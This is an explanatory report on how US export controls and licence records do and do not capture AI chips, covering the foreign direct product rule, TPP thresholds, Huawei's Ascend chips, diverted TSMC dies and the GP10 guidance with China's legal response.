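# AI chips that US export records do not show: Huawei Ascend, diverted TSMC dies and Chinese domestic production

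## What US export records show and which AI chips leave none

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get the US government's permission before sending powerful AI chips to certain countries and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in civilian goods that also have military uses. BIS first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules many times since, most recently in November 2026. The rules are meant to keep computing power away from China and other rivals. They also create paperwork, because a company applying for permission must tell BIS what it is shipping and to whom.

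An analyst with access to all of those files could try to work out how many AI chips exist and where they are, which is roughly the information needed to enforce a limit on AI training. The files would work quite well for some chips, but they would be out of date or wrong for others. They would contain almost nothing on Ascend, the line of AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, although Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026.

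### What creates a record

The fullest record is the licence application, which the exporter files online with BIS. It gives the item, quantity, value, parties to the sale and intended use. For AI chips, the applicant must also state the total computing power of each item, according to the August 2026 text of the EAR on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations. An analyst can therefore add up computing power without looking up every chip model. But a licence only permits the export, so the buyer may take fewer chips than BIS approved, or none.

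Some sales need no licence but must be reported. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that introduced this requirement, says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with someone other than the declared buyer. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent can receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction.

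BIS officials also make pre-licence checks on proposed buyers and post-shipment verifications, which are visits to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be. A visit shows only where the chips were that day, and BIS can't make many of them. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

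BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three acts that can require a licence, including exports, which are shipments out of the United States, and re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. Re-exports matter a great deal for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's, and a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia may never enter the United States. If a chip passes through Singapore on its way to Japan, only Japan counts as the destination.

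An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If a Malaysian data centre sells its servers to the company next door, the servers don't cross a border or go through customs, but under US law the sale is a transfer and may need a licence. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre abroad also needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, even if the chips stay where they are. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that comply will create records of chips that may have had none before.

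All of this applies only to items "subject to the EAR", meaning those within US export jurisdiction. BIS warns that such items do not necessarily need a licence. That depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. For example, an Nvidia chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a Japanese company's data centre in Japan is subject to the EAR, because a foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that BIS has kept the worldwide scope of that rule for advanced chips. In the same month, though, BIS formally withdrew a worldwide licence requirement that it had never enforced. The sale to Japan is therefore lawful and ordinarily needs no licence, so there is no licence file for an analyst to find. If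 the Japanese company later wants to sell the chip to China, it will need a licence, and BIS may first learn of the chip from that application.

Some licence requirements depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign companies and other organisations that it considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. A seller may need a licence to send a listed company goods that its competitors can buy without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it then suspended the change, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an affiliate that is not on the list by name can still buy many goods without creating a licence record. Advanced AI chips still need a licence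 if the affiliate's ultimate parent is Chinese, whether or not the affiliate is listed.

### How companies make an AI chip

People use "chip" both for a single piece of silicon and for the finished device, and a count that mixes the two can be badly wrong. A designer, which usually owns no factory, draws the circuits and sends the plans to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry makes many copies of the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by patterning, etching and depositing one layer after another. Each copy, once cut from the wafer, is called a die. Dies that do the calculations are called logic dies.

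A logic die is of little use for modern AI without fast memory, since it would be idle much of the time for lack of data. Most AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory dies stacked on top of one another. In the last step, packaging, a company places the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a base layer (usually silicon) with very dense wiring, and encloses everything as one device. This device, called the package, is what a customer buys and what most people mean by "an AI chip".

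| Step | Nvidia chip | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China); TSMC for many of the dies in the 910C |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Samsung and SK Hynix for the 910C; CXMT and XMC (China) for much of the 950 series |
| Packaging | TSMC, with a method called CoWoS | Contract packaging firms in China |

The number of dies in a package varies. Foundries can't make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power join several together. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei shrank them because it now depends more on SMIC. Defects are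 scattered across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, which quickly makes large dies expensive to produce on a less mature process.

Chips are hard to count because dies, memory and packages can travel separately and sit in warehouses for a long time. A million of these logic dies make at most half a million Ascends, and only if Huawei can find the memory. The US classification can also change along the way. HBM sold separately has its own entry on the US control list, but once a company packages it with a processor, the combined device normally counts as a processor. An analyst who added memory licences to finished-chip licences would therefore be mixing components with complete devices.

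### Measuring a chip's computing power

Counting packages is not enough either, because one package may do many times the work of another. BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which it defines in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Datasheet figures usually include this doubling, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the inputs. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together. If it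 can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data ("sparsity"), but BIS excludes that figure.

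The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 2,000 trillion at 4 bits. Either way its TPP is about 8,000, roughly half that of an H100. An analyst adding up different kinds of chips can therefore count each Ascend 950 as about half an H100.

Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into category 3A090, the US control category for advanced AI chips. So do data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they also have a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimetre of silicon. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800, and the Ascend 950's is also well above it, so Huawei's chip would count as an advanced AI chip under the US government's own criteria.

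TPP leaves out memory, which is a weakness. The two versions of the Ascend 950 use the same logic dies and have the same TPP, but one moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes per second and the other at 4. They therefore perform very differently on work that depends on memory speed, such as producing a chatbot's answer word by word. TPP also leaves out software, and Epoch AI judges Huawei's to be far less mature than Nvidia's, so a Huawei chip with half the TPP of an H100 probably delivers less than half its performance in practice.

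### Three classes of chip

AI chips fall into three classes: those subject to the EAR that appear in US export records, those subject to the EAR that do not appear, and those outside the EAR.

When a Chinese company buys Nvidia's H200 under licence, the chip is subject to the EAR and the sale is recorded. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell such chips to China case by case. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the conditions include certifications from the exporter and US testing. For such a sale, the analyst has the model, quantity, buyer and destination. This record can still become outdated if the buyer passes the chips on without reporting it.

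Chips that are subject to the EAR can go unrecorded for different reasons. The sale to Japan was lawful and needed no licence, so nobody applied for one. Other chips are diverted. TSMC made logic dies in Taiwan that reached Huawei through another company, although US rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. No licence file names Huawei as the buyer of those dies, because no one asked for permission to supply it.

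The parties sometimes disagree about whether a sale needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the subsidiary buying them is in another country. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have used an 18-month gap in enforcement to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed. The officials' position has some support, since CSIS described the same restriction on foreign subsidiaries as already in force for AI chips under the October 2023 rules. But Morrison Foerster trace a real lack of clarity to May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce a rule that had restated some of its earlier guidance. The dispute doesn't affect the count,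 because BIS has no licence files on any sales made without applications.

BIS claims no jurisdiction over chips outside the EAR, so nobody has to report them to BIS. A hypothetical example is a small Chinese chip with a TPP of 400 that runs image recognition in security cameras. A Chinese foundry makes it for a Chinese designer, no company on the Entity List is involved, and controlled US parts make up no more than 25% of its value, the usual limit for foreign goods going to China. Its performance is also too low for the rules on foreign-made AI chips to apply.

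The Ascend 950 is harder to classify under the EAR. Huawei designs it, SMIC makes its logic dies and much of its memory comes from Chinese suppliers, so it appears to fall outside the rules. But if SMIC relies on US equipment or software to make the dies, a foreign direct product rule may make the chip subject to the EAR. Either way, US export records are unlikely to show it, because Huawei has little reason to ask BIS for a licence to sell its own chips in China. If the chip is subject to the EAR, however, BIS has a legal basis for questioning and penalising companies outside China that buy it, ship it or help to make it, and their records may be the only ones available.

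## Deciding whether US law reaches a foreign-made chip

The legal status of the Ascend 950 depends more on the machines in SMIC's factories than on who designed it. If a factory in Shanghai or Taiwan uses an etching machine built to US designs, the United States may claim jurisdiction over the factory's chips, even if no American company handles them and they never enter US territory. The legal basis is the foreign direct product (FDP) rule, 15 CFR 734.9, which is a set of rules that BIS has added over the years, each covering different goods or buyers.

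Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is, is subject to the EAR. Foreign goods are also subject to the EAR if their controlled US content exceeds a limit, usually 25% but 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. These grounds do not cover most chips made in Asia. A die from TSMC contains hardly any US parts, because equipment such as an etching machine does not become part of the die. The FDP rule covers such a die because of how TSMC made it.

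### The test, step by step

The procedure has three steps:

1. Product test: did specified US technology or software directly produce the item, or did a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology? Some versions of the rule also require the item to be of a certain type, such as an advanced AI chip.
2. Destination or end-user test: is the item going to a place, buyer or use that the same version covers, and does the seller know it?
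3. Licence test: if the item passes both tests, do its category, destination, buyer and use require a licence, and does an exception apply?

An item must pass the first two tests, product and destination, under the same version of the rule. Passing them under any one version is enough, so an analyst has to try each version before concluding that a chip is outside the EAR.

The product test depends on the term "direct product". BIS's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules* (2024), defines it as the immediate product "produced directly by the use of technology or software". In the EAR, "technology" means information, such as blueprints or process instructions, not machinery. A machine built from US blueprints is therefore a direct product of US technology, but a chip made on that machine usually isn't, because it comes from the blueprints only indirectly, through the machine.

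This is why the regulation also covers goods from any plant with even one "major component" that is itself a direct product of US technology or software. A major component is equipment "essential to" production, which expressly includes testing equipment. The rule applies to equipment "whether made in the United States or a foreign country", so a deposition machine that an American company builds in Singapore from its US designs can count.

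The US technology or software must belong to certain categories on the US control list. For chips, these categories cover much of what is used to design and make electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment, including some fairly ordinary technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory in the world has machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, the largest US suppliers. An analyst can therefore assume that an advanced die passes this part of the test unless good evidence shows otherwise.

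The destination or end-user test usually depends on the seller's "knowledge". Under the EAR, this includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids learning the facts. A foundry therefore can't escape the rule by not asking an obviously suspicious customer who will use the chips, though it may escape if the customer deceives it well enough.

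### How the rule grew

BIS has mostly extended the rule after a company found a way to keep buying chips or a chip designer found a way to keep selling them.

After BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, sellers needed a licence to send it goods subject to the EAR. Most of TSMC's chips were not subject to the EAR, because they had too little US content and the FDP rule of the time covered only foreign goods under national security controls, which did not apply to most phone and network chips. TSMC therefore kept making Huawei's most advanced chips in Taiwan, with US equipment, for more than a year after the listing.

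In May 2020 BIS wrote a version of the rule for Huawei. It covered chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with US equipment, but Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek. BIS removed the design condition that August. The Huawei version now covers a foreign-made item if Huawei is a party to the transaction, for example as "purchaser" or "end-user", or if the item will go into any part, component or equipment that Huawei produces, buys or orders. It applies regardless of the item's performance and includes unfinished wafers. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020.

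Lawyers call this the footnote 1 rule because a footnote on the Entity List marks the Huawei companies it covers. In February 2022 BIS gathered the different versions into section 734.9. Global Compliance News' *BIS Issues Final Rule* (2022) notes that this reorganisation did not change the rule's substance.

The Huawei version did not cover other Chinese companies that wanted AI chips, so BIS added three more versions in October 2022. The footnote 4 rule applied the Huawei approach to certain other Chinese organisations. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a training provider's guide, describes them as organisations that the US government linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. The advanced computing rule covers chips based on their performance, whether or not the buyer is on a list. The supercomputer rule covers any foreign-made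 item, whatever its performance, if the seller knows that it is for a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet.

Under the October 2022 limits, a chip counted as advanced only if it both computed fast enough and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as its A100 but fell outside the limits because its connection ran at 400 gigabytes per second. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued that October, dropped the connection speed and adopted the limits on TPP and on TPP per square millimetre that still define 3A090.

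The same rule created a lower tier of 3A090 for less powerful data-centre chips. It covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92 per square millimetre, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. The rule also introduced the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates to 17 November 2023. BIS also put two Chinese designers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries on the Entity List under footnote 4. Foundries have needed a licence to send them chips since then, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

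By 2024 the main worry was chips that China made for itself, and the advanced computing rule could do little about those. BIS (2024) therefore added FDP rules on the supply of chipmaking machines, meant to impair China's ability to produce "advanced-node integrated circuits". For processors, this means roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation and newer.

One of these December 2024 rules covers specified advanced machines going to China. The other, the footnote 5 rule, covers a wider range of machines going to marked companies. Its current text also covers machines for unlisted companies at sites in China that make advanced processors or memory, so a chipmaker can't avoid it by operating a fab through a new company. Under both rules, a foreign-made machine can meet the product test by containing a single chip made with US equipment. Most modern machines contain such chips, so a great deal of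 foreign equipment meets the test. But BIS exempted shipments from a number of countries from the new licence requirements, including Japan and the Netherlands. That left these two countries, which are among the most important suppliers, to apply their own controls.

BIS also added HBM to category 3A090 in December 2024. The advanced computing rule already applied to everything in that category, so it now covered HBM made in South Korea with US equipment.

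| Version | Added | Foreign-made goods covered | Destination, buyer or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Before 2019 | Goods under national security controls | China, Russia and certain other countries |
| Huawei (footnote 1) | May 2020, widened in August 2020 | Any item | Huawei is a party, or the item will go into something it makes or buys |
| Other marked companies (footnote 4) | October 2022 | Any item | As for Huawei |
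| Advanced computing | October 2022, widened in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | AI chips, computers containing them, and HBM | Anywhere in the world |
| Supercomputer | October 2022 | Any item | A supercomputer in China |
| Chipmaking equipment | December 2024 | Specified advanced machines | China and other countries under US arms embargoes |
| Advanced fabs (footnote 5) | December 2024 | A wider range of machines | Marked companies, and sites in China that make advanced chips |

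Every version in the table also requires US technology, software or equipment somewhere in production.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the advanced computing rule worldwide in January 2025. According to BIS's 2024 table, the advanced computing rule had previously applied only to certain destinations, and to buyers headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The current text covers chips "destined to any location worldwide". The rule of 19 November 2026 repealed most of the *AI Diffusion Rule* but kept this wording.

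For AI chips, the November 2026 rule mainly changes the licence test, by adding requirements for five countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies. It also restores the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. According to Morrison Foerster, sellers can't rely on the usual allowance for small amounts of US content under the data-centre requirement. A controlled US chip inside a foreign server still counts as a controlled chip.

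### Four chips run through the test

An Nvidia H200 whose dies TSMC made in Taiwan passes the product test because TSMC uses US equipment and the chip's computing power puts it in category 3A090. It also passes the destination test, because that test covers every destination. The H200 is therefore subject to the EAR wherever it is going.

Whether the seller needs a licence then depends on the buyer. A sale to a French company for its own data centre in France, like the sale to Japan, ordinarily needs no licence. A sale to a Chinese company's French subsidiary needs one, as does a sale to a buyer in China.

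The second chip is a die that TSMC makes for a Chinese designer that is not on the Entity List. TSMC's US equipment satisfies one half of the product test, but the advanced computing rule also requires the die to be in a listed category. Suppose the designer orders a die like the one in the Ascend 950, with a TPP of about 4,000 and an area of about 400 square millimetres. The TPP is below the main limit of 4,800, but TPP divided by area is about 10 per square millimetre, well above the threshold of 5.92. A die for data centres therefore still falls into 3A090, even if it is one of two dies that make up a more powerful chip.

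TSMC would then need a licence because the designer has its headquarters in China, even if the designer asked for delivery to an office in another country. The rule also makes the design files subject to the EAR if they were produced with US software that the rule specifies and a company headquartered in China developed them for making "a mask or an integrated circuit wafer or die". (A mask is the patterned plate that the foundry uses to project a circuit onto a wafer.) A Chinese designer may therefore come under US law by sending its own design to Taiwan.

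If the designer instead orders a modest processor for a television, US law does not apply to the sale, because the die is not in 3A090, the designer is not marked on the Entity List and no other version applies. But if TSMC knows that the dies are for Huawei, the Huawei version applies and they are subject to the EAR, however weak they are.

A hidden buyer therefore matters most for weaker dies. For a powerful AI die, the designer's Chinese headquarters should already lead to a licence application, so a company secretly buying for Huawei must also keep the foundry from recognising the die. This is a real risk, since the diverted TSMC dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese designer. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2025, now presumes that certain advanced dies are restricted AI chips unless the designer or the chip passes specified checks.

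The third chip is an Ascend 950 that SMIC makes in China on production lines containing machines from the big American suppliers. Its TPP of about 8,000 is well within the range that 3A090 controls. The advanced computing rule therefore applies even if the chip never leaves China, because "any location worldwide" includes China. The Huawei version of the rule also applies, because SMIC knows that Huawei ordered the dies. BIS took a similar view of earlier Ascends in its 2025 guidance.

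The Ascend 950 is therefore very probably subject to the EAR, although only a list of the equipment on the production line would settle it. The conclusion is more secure because the two versions overlap. The advanced computing rule would cover the chip because of its performance, even if Huawei ordered it through an affiliate that was not marked on the Entity List. If the chip were too weak for 3A090, the Huawei version would still apply because of the buyer.

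The last chip is a hypothetical AI chip as powerful as the Ascend 950, made in a fab that has no US equipment, technology or software. If it contains few or no US parts, it fails the product test under every version, regardless of its buyer or speed. BIS would have no jurisdiction over its sale in China or its export to, say, Malaysia.

It is hard to show that a real chip is outside the reach of US law. A chipmaking tool from a Chinese or Dutch company may still be a direct product of US technology. The designer may have used software from Synopsys or Cadence, the American companies that dominate chip design tools, although a lawyer could argue that the direct product of such software is the design and not the chip. The memory needs its own test, because HBM from South Korea may be subject to the EAR even if the logic dies beside it are not. To conclude that a chip is outside US law, an analyst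 needs the equipment list, the design tools and the source of the memory, and a manufacturer's announcement that the chip is "fully domestic" does not establish any of them.

### Where the test leaves gaps

#### Chips just below the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule. Its TPP is about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier of 3A090 begins. Its die area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of about 2.9, just below the limit of 3.2. The chip therefore stayed outside 3A090, although it is very useful. An H100 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20, but the H20 moves data to and from memory faster. An analyst who counted only chips in 3A090 would leave out every H20.

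BIS can require a licence for such a chip without changing the published limits. Section 734.9 allows it to tell a company that specific foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and need a licence. It can do so orally if it confirms the decision in writing within two working days. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this to its investors, but a private company might not have disclosed it. The published rules therefore do not identify every sale that needs a licence.

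The supercomputer rule covers part of the same gap. An H20 performs about 44 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so about 4,500 of them reach the rule's limit of 200 quadrillion. If the chips fit within the specified volume and the seller knows that they are for such a system in China, they can be subject to the EAR even though each one is below the 3A090 limits. The rule doesn't apply if the seller doesn't know this, which may happen when the seller supplies the chips in small batches through several distributors.

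#### What the seller knows

Since the advanced computing rule began to apply worldwide, the seller's knowledge has mattered little to whether a powerful AI chip is subject to the EAR. It still matters a great deal for weaker chips, because the Huawei and supercomputer rules depend on it. Suppose a foundry sells two identical batches of television processors, believing that both are for a television manufacturer, and both end up at Huawei. If the foundry had good reason to suspect this for only one batch, only that batch was subject to the EAR, and examining the chips would not show which batch it was.

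Knowledge also affects the licence test for powerful chips. A distributor in France may believe that its customer is French when the real buyer is in China. The chips are subject to the EAR throughout, but the distributor sees no need to apply for a licence, so BIS receives no application.

Companies can ask their suppliers for a certificate stating that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain destinations or buyers. BIS provides a model certificate for an employee of the supplier to sign, but doesn't require anyone to use it and warns companies not to treat it as their only check. The certificates could be useful evidence of which foundry made which chips, for someone counting them. But they stay in company files, so BIS would have to know which company to ask.

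BIS has suspended its affiliates rule, which would automatically apply the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule to companies at least half owned by Huawei. For now, a foundry dealing with an affiliate that is not on the Entity List has to consider whether Huawei itself is a party, or whether the dies will go into something Huawei makes or orders. That may be clear if the affiliate only does purchasing for Huawei, but it is much less clear if the affiliate has its own business.

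#### Transfers inside China

An Ascend chip can change hands several times without crossing a border. SMIC sends the wafers to a packaging company, which sends finished chips to Huawei, and Huawei sells them to a cloud provider. If the dies are subject to the EAR, any of these steps may be an in-country transfer that needs a US licence. A Chinese company would then have to apply to BIS for permission to make a domestic transfer, and BIS would probably refuse.

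BIS can't easily find out about the transfers any other way. Part 734 authorises its officials to investigate and inspect abroad, but "to the extent possible" they must act consistently with the host government's laws. In China, they therefore depend on the cooperation of a government that wants Huawei to succeed. This is a gap in enforcement and records, since the chips remain within US jurisdiction whether or not anyone applies for a licence.

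#### Fabs that replace US tools

The Chinese government has pressed chipmakers to buy domestic equipment, and Chinese suppliers have improved quickly in areas such as etching and cleaning. The legal position changes more slowly. If SMIC replaced nine in ten of the US machines on a production line, the chips would still pass the product test as long as one essential US machine remained. Even a Chinese replacement could count if its manufacturer built it using US-origin technology, such as copied blueprints.

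Testing and packaging could also bring a chip under US jurisdiction. In its notes on the chipmaking equipment rules, BIS treats "assembly, testing, and packaging" as part of producing an integrated circuit. A die from a fab with no US equipment might therefore come under the EAR once another company tested it on an American machine.

Evidence that US law reaches SMIC's chips will probably disappear before the jurisdiction itself does. US suppliers learn about a factory by selling it machines, delivering parts and sending engineers. As the factory buys less from them, they know less about what it makes and which of their older machines still run. If SMIC eventually removed the last essential US machine, identical chips made before and after the removal could have different legal status, so an analyst would need production dates as well as model names.

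### The objection that the rule overreaches

Many governments and lawyers object to the rule in principle, because governments normally regulate what happens on their territory and what their own citizens and companies do. Under the rule, a Taiwanese company can make a chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, under a contract that is lawful in both places, and still break US law because of a machine it bought years earlier. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) notes that a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and that a company needs no American factory, employees or exports to be at risk.

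The dispute is much older than the chip controls. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using US technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States can't use them to claim jurisdiction over the people who hold them. The administration withdrew the measures within months.

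China similarly objects to the chip rules as "long-arm jurisdiction", but it has also copied the method. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths or rare-earth technology would need a Chinese licence, then suspended the measure a month later. If many countries made such claims, a chip could need permission from several governments with opposing aims.

The US government replies that jurisdiction follows the technology. A foundry that buys US equipment gets something it could not easily obtain elsewhere, and the government says it may attach conditions to its use. BIS bases its authority on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress allowed it to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction". The Act gives BIS authority under US law, but it doesn't answer the objection about how far US jurisdiction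 should extend.

The reply's practical argument is stronger. Between May 2019 and September 2020, Huawei was on the Entity List but could still get its best chips from a foundry full of US equipment. A control that stopped at the US border would have cost American suppliers sales without keeping those chips from Huawei. BIS has also made some concessions to other governments, such as exempting equipment from Japan and the Netherlands.

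TSMC had reason to obey the rule whether or not it accepted the legal argument, because it depends on US equipment, software and customers, and losing them would have hurt it far more than losing Huawei. Foreign companies in that position have good reason to keep records and answer BIS's questions. SMIC has much less to lose, because the United States already restricts what it can buy, and it would risk serious trouble at home if it refused to supply Huawei. The US claim of jurisdiction over an Ascend die may be equally valid whether TSMC or SMIC made it, but BIS is much more likely to get production records from TSMC.

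## Handling chips that US law claims but no licence records

BIS can't make SMIC hand over its production records, but it can threaten the companies that buy the chips. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which BIS issued on 13 May, warns that Huawei and its suppliers probably broke US export controls when they designed and made the Ascend chips, and that anyone who uses one risks breaking those controls too.

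The warning covers any chip that meets the 3A090 limits and was designed or made by a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, including a company abroad whose ultimate parent is from one of those countries. BIS names three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and says the list is illustrative. Huawei announced the Ascend 950 four months later, so the notice doesn't name it, but the chip is powerful enough to be covered.

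BIS's reasoning starts from the direct-product test, which it thinks these chips probably pass. Someone would then have needed a licence at one or more of these points:

1. The designer sends its design files to the foundry.
2. The foundry delivers the chips to the designer or seller.
3. A company that the Entity List marks with footnote 1 or 4, such as Huawei, takes part in the deal.

BIS presumes that a violation took place unless it granted those licences. It is well placed to judge this because it would have issued them itself, so the missing licence record is in effect the evidence that someone broke the law.

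The presumption is more secure for 910Cs with TSMC dies than for chips with SMIC dies, because BIS has to infer what equipment SMIC used.

### What General Prohibition 10 forbids

General Prohibition 10 (GP10) of the EAR forbids people to deal in an item when they know that someone has violated the rules in connection with it, or is about to. It works a little like a law against handling stolen goods, because a buyer can break it without having had any part in the original violation.

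The prohibition covers far more than sales. Applied to a server full of Ascends, it could reach all of these companies:

| Acts that GP10 covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordering, buying, selling | A telecoms company orders the server from a distributor |
| Financing | A bank lends the company the money |
| Transporting, forwarding, storing | A freight company delivers the server or keeps it in a warehouse |
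| Using | A cloud provider runs a customer's AI model on it |
| Servicing | A contractor repairs it |
| Lending, disposing of | The owner lends it to a university or scraps it |

To be liable, each company must also know of the violation or be aware that one is highly probable. The guidance is meant to establish that knowledge. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, explains that by warning the whole industry, BIS has made it very hard for a buyer to plead ignorance.

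A buyer who wants to go ahead should first confirm with the supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the foundry and the delivery of the finished chip from the foundry. Huawei would have to show US licences that it has probably never asked for. According to CM Trade Law, the licence exceptions that BIS offers for some advanced chips don't help either, because GP10 requires a separate waiver.

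There is one exemption. BIS says it won't take action against people who obtain a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for example by destructive testing. A laboratory can therefore buy an Ascend and cut it open, but the exemption doesn't cover using the chip to run a chatbot.

How far the prohibition extends beyond the chip itself is unclear. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials have told industry groups that most activities connected with such a chip raise a GP10 issue. Their examples were exporting a part for someone else to build into an Ascend server and providing a software update that supports the chip's use, which they would treat as servicing the chip. Lichtenbaum doubts the legal basis for this, since the company supplying the part arguably never uses or services the Ascend. When he wrote in August 2025, BIS had not put the broad reading in an official document.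 The guidance also leaves the regulation unchanged, so BIS would probably still have to show a violation in a contested case.

### The change of wording and China's response

BIS announced the guidance in a press release that also promised to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. In the first version, BIS said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days BIS replaced this wording, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) and the American magazine Fortune (2025) reported. The current text of the release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "alerting industry to the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs". It is still dated 13 May, with no indication that BIS changed it.

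The change made less difference than it might seem. The guidance still addresses "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad", so BIS still claims worldwide reach. BIS dropped the flat statement that every use is a violation, which was always hard to reconcile with a presumption.

The Chinese commerce ministry considered even the revised wording discriminatory, according to Li (2025) in *China Urges U.S. to Stop Undercutting Trade Talks with AI Chip Guidance*. On 19 May it accused the United States of undermining the agreement to cut tariffs that the two governments had just reached in Geneva. On 21 May it threatened legal action. *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that anyone "implementing or assisting in the enforcement of these US restrictions" may be breaking Chinese law. The ministry named the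 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) describes as giving Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions. At its regular press conference on 22 May, the ministry said that US abuse of export controls "violates international law" and promised "resolute measures" (MOFCOM, 2025).

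One of China's later measures was an investigation into whether US chip policy discriminates against the country. MOFCOM's announcement cites export controls on advanced computing chips but doesn't mention Ascend.

On 2 May 2026, a year after the threat, the ministry forbade people and companies in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), this was the first order under China's 2021 rules against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. It does not concern chips, but it showed that China was prepared to act on this kind of threat, and the ministry could presumably issue a similar order for Ascends.

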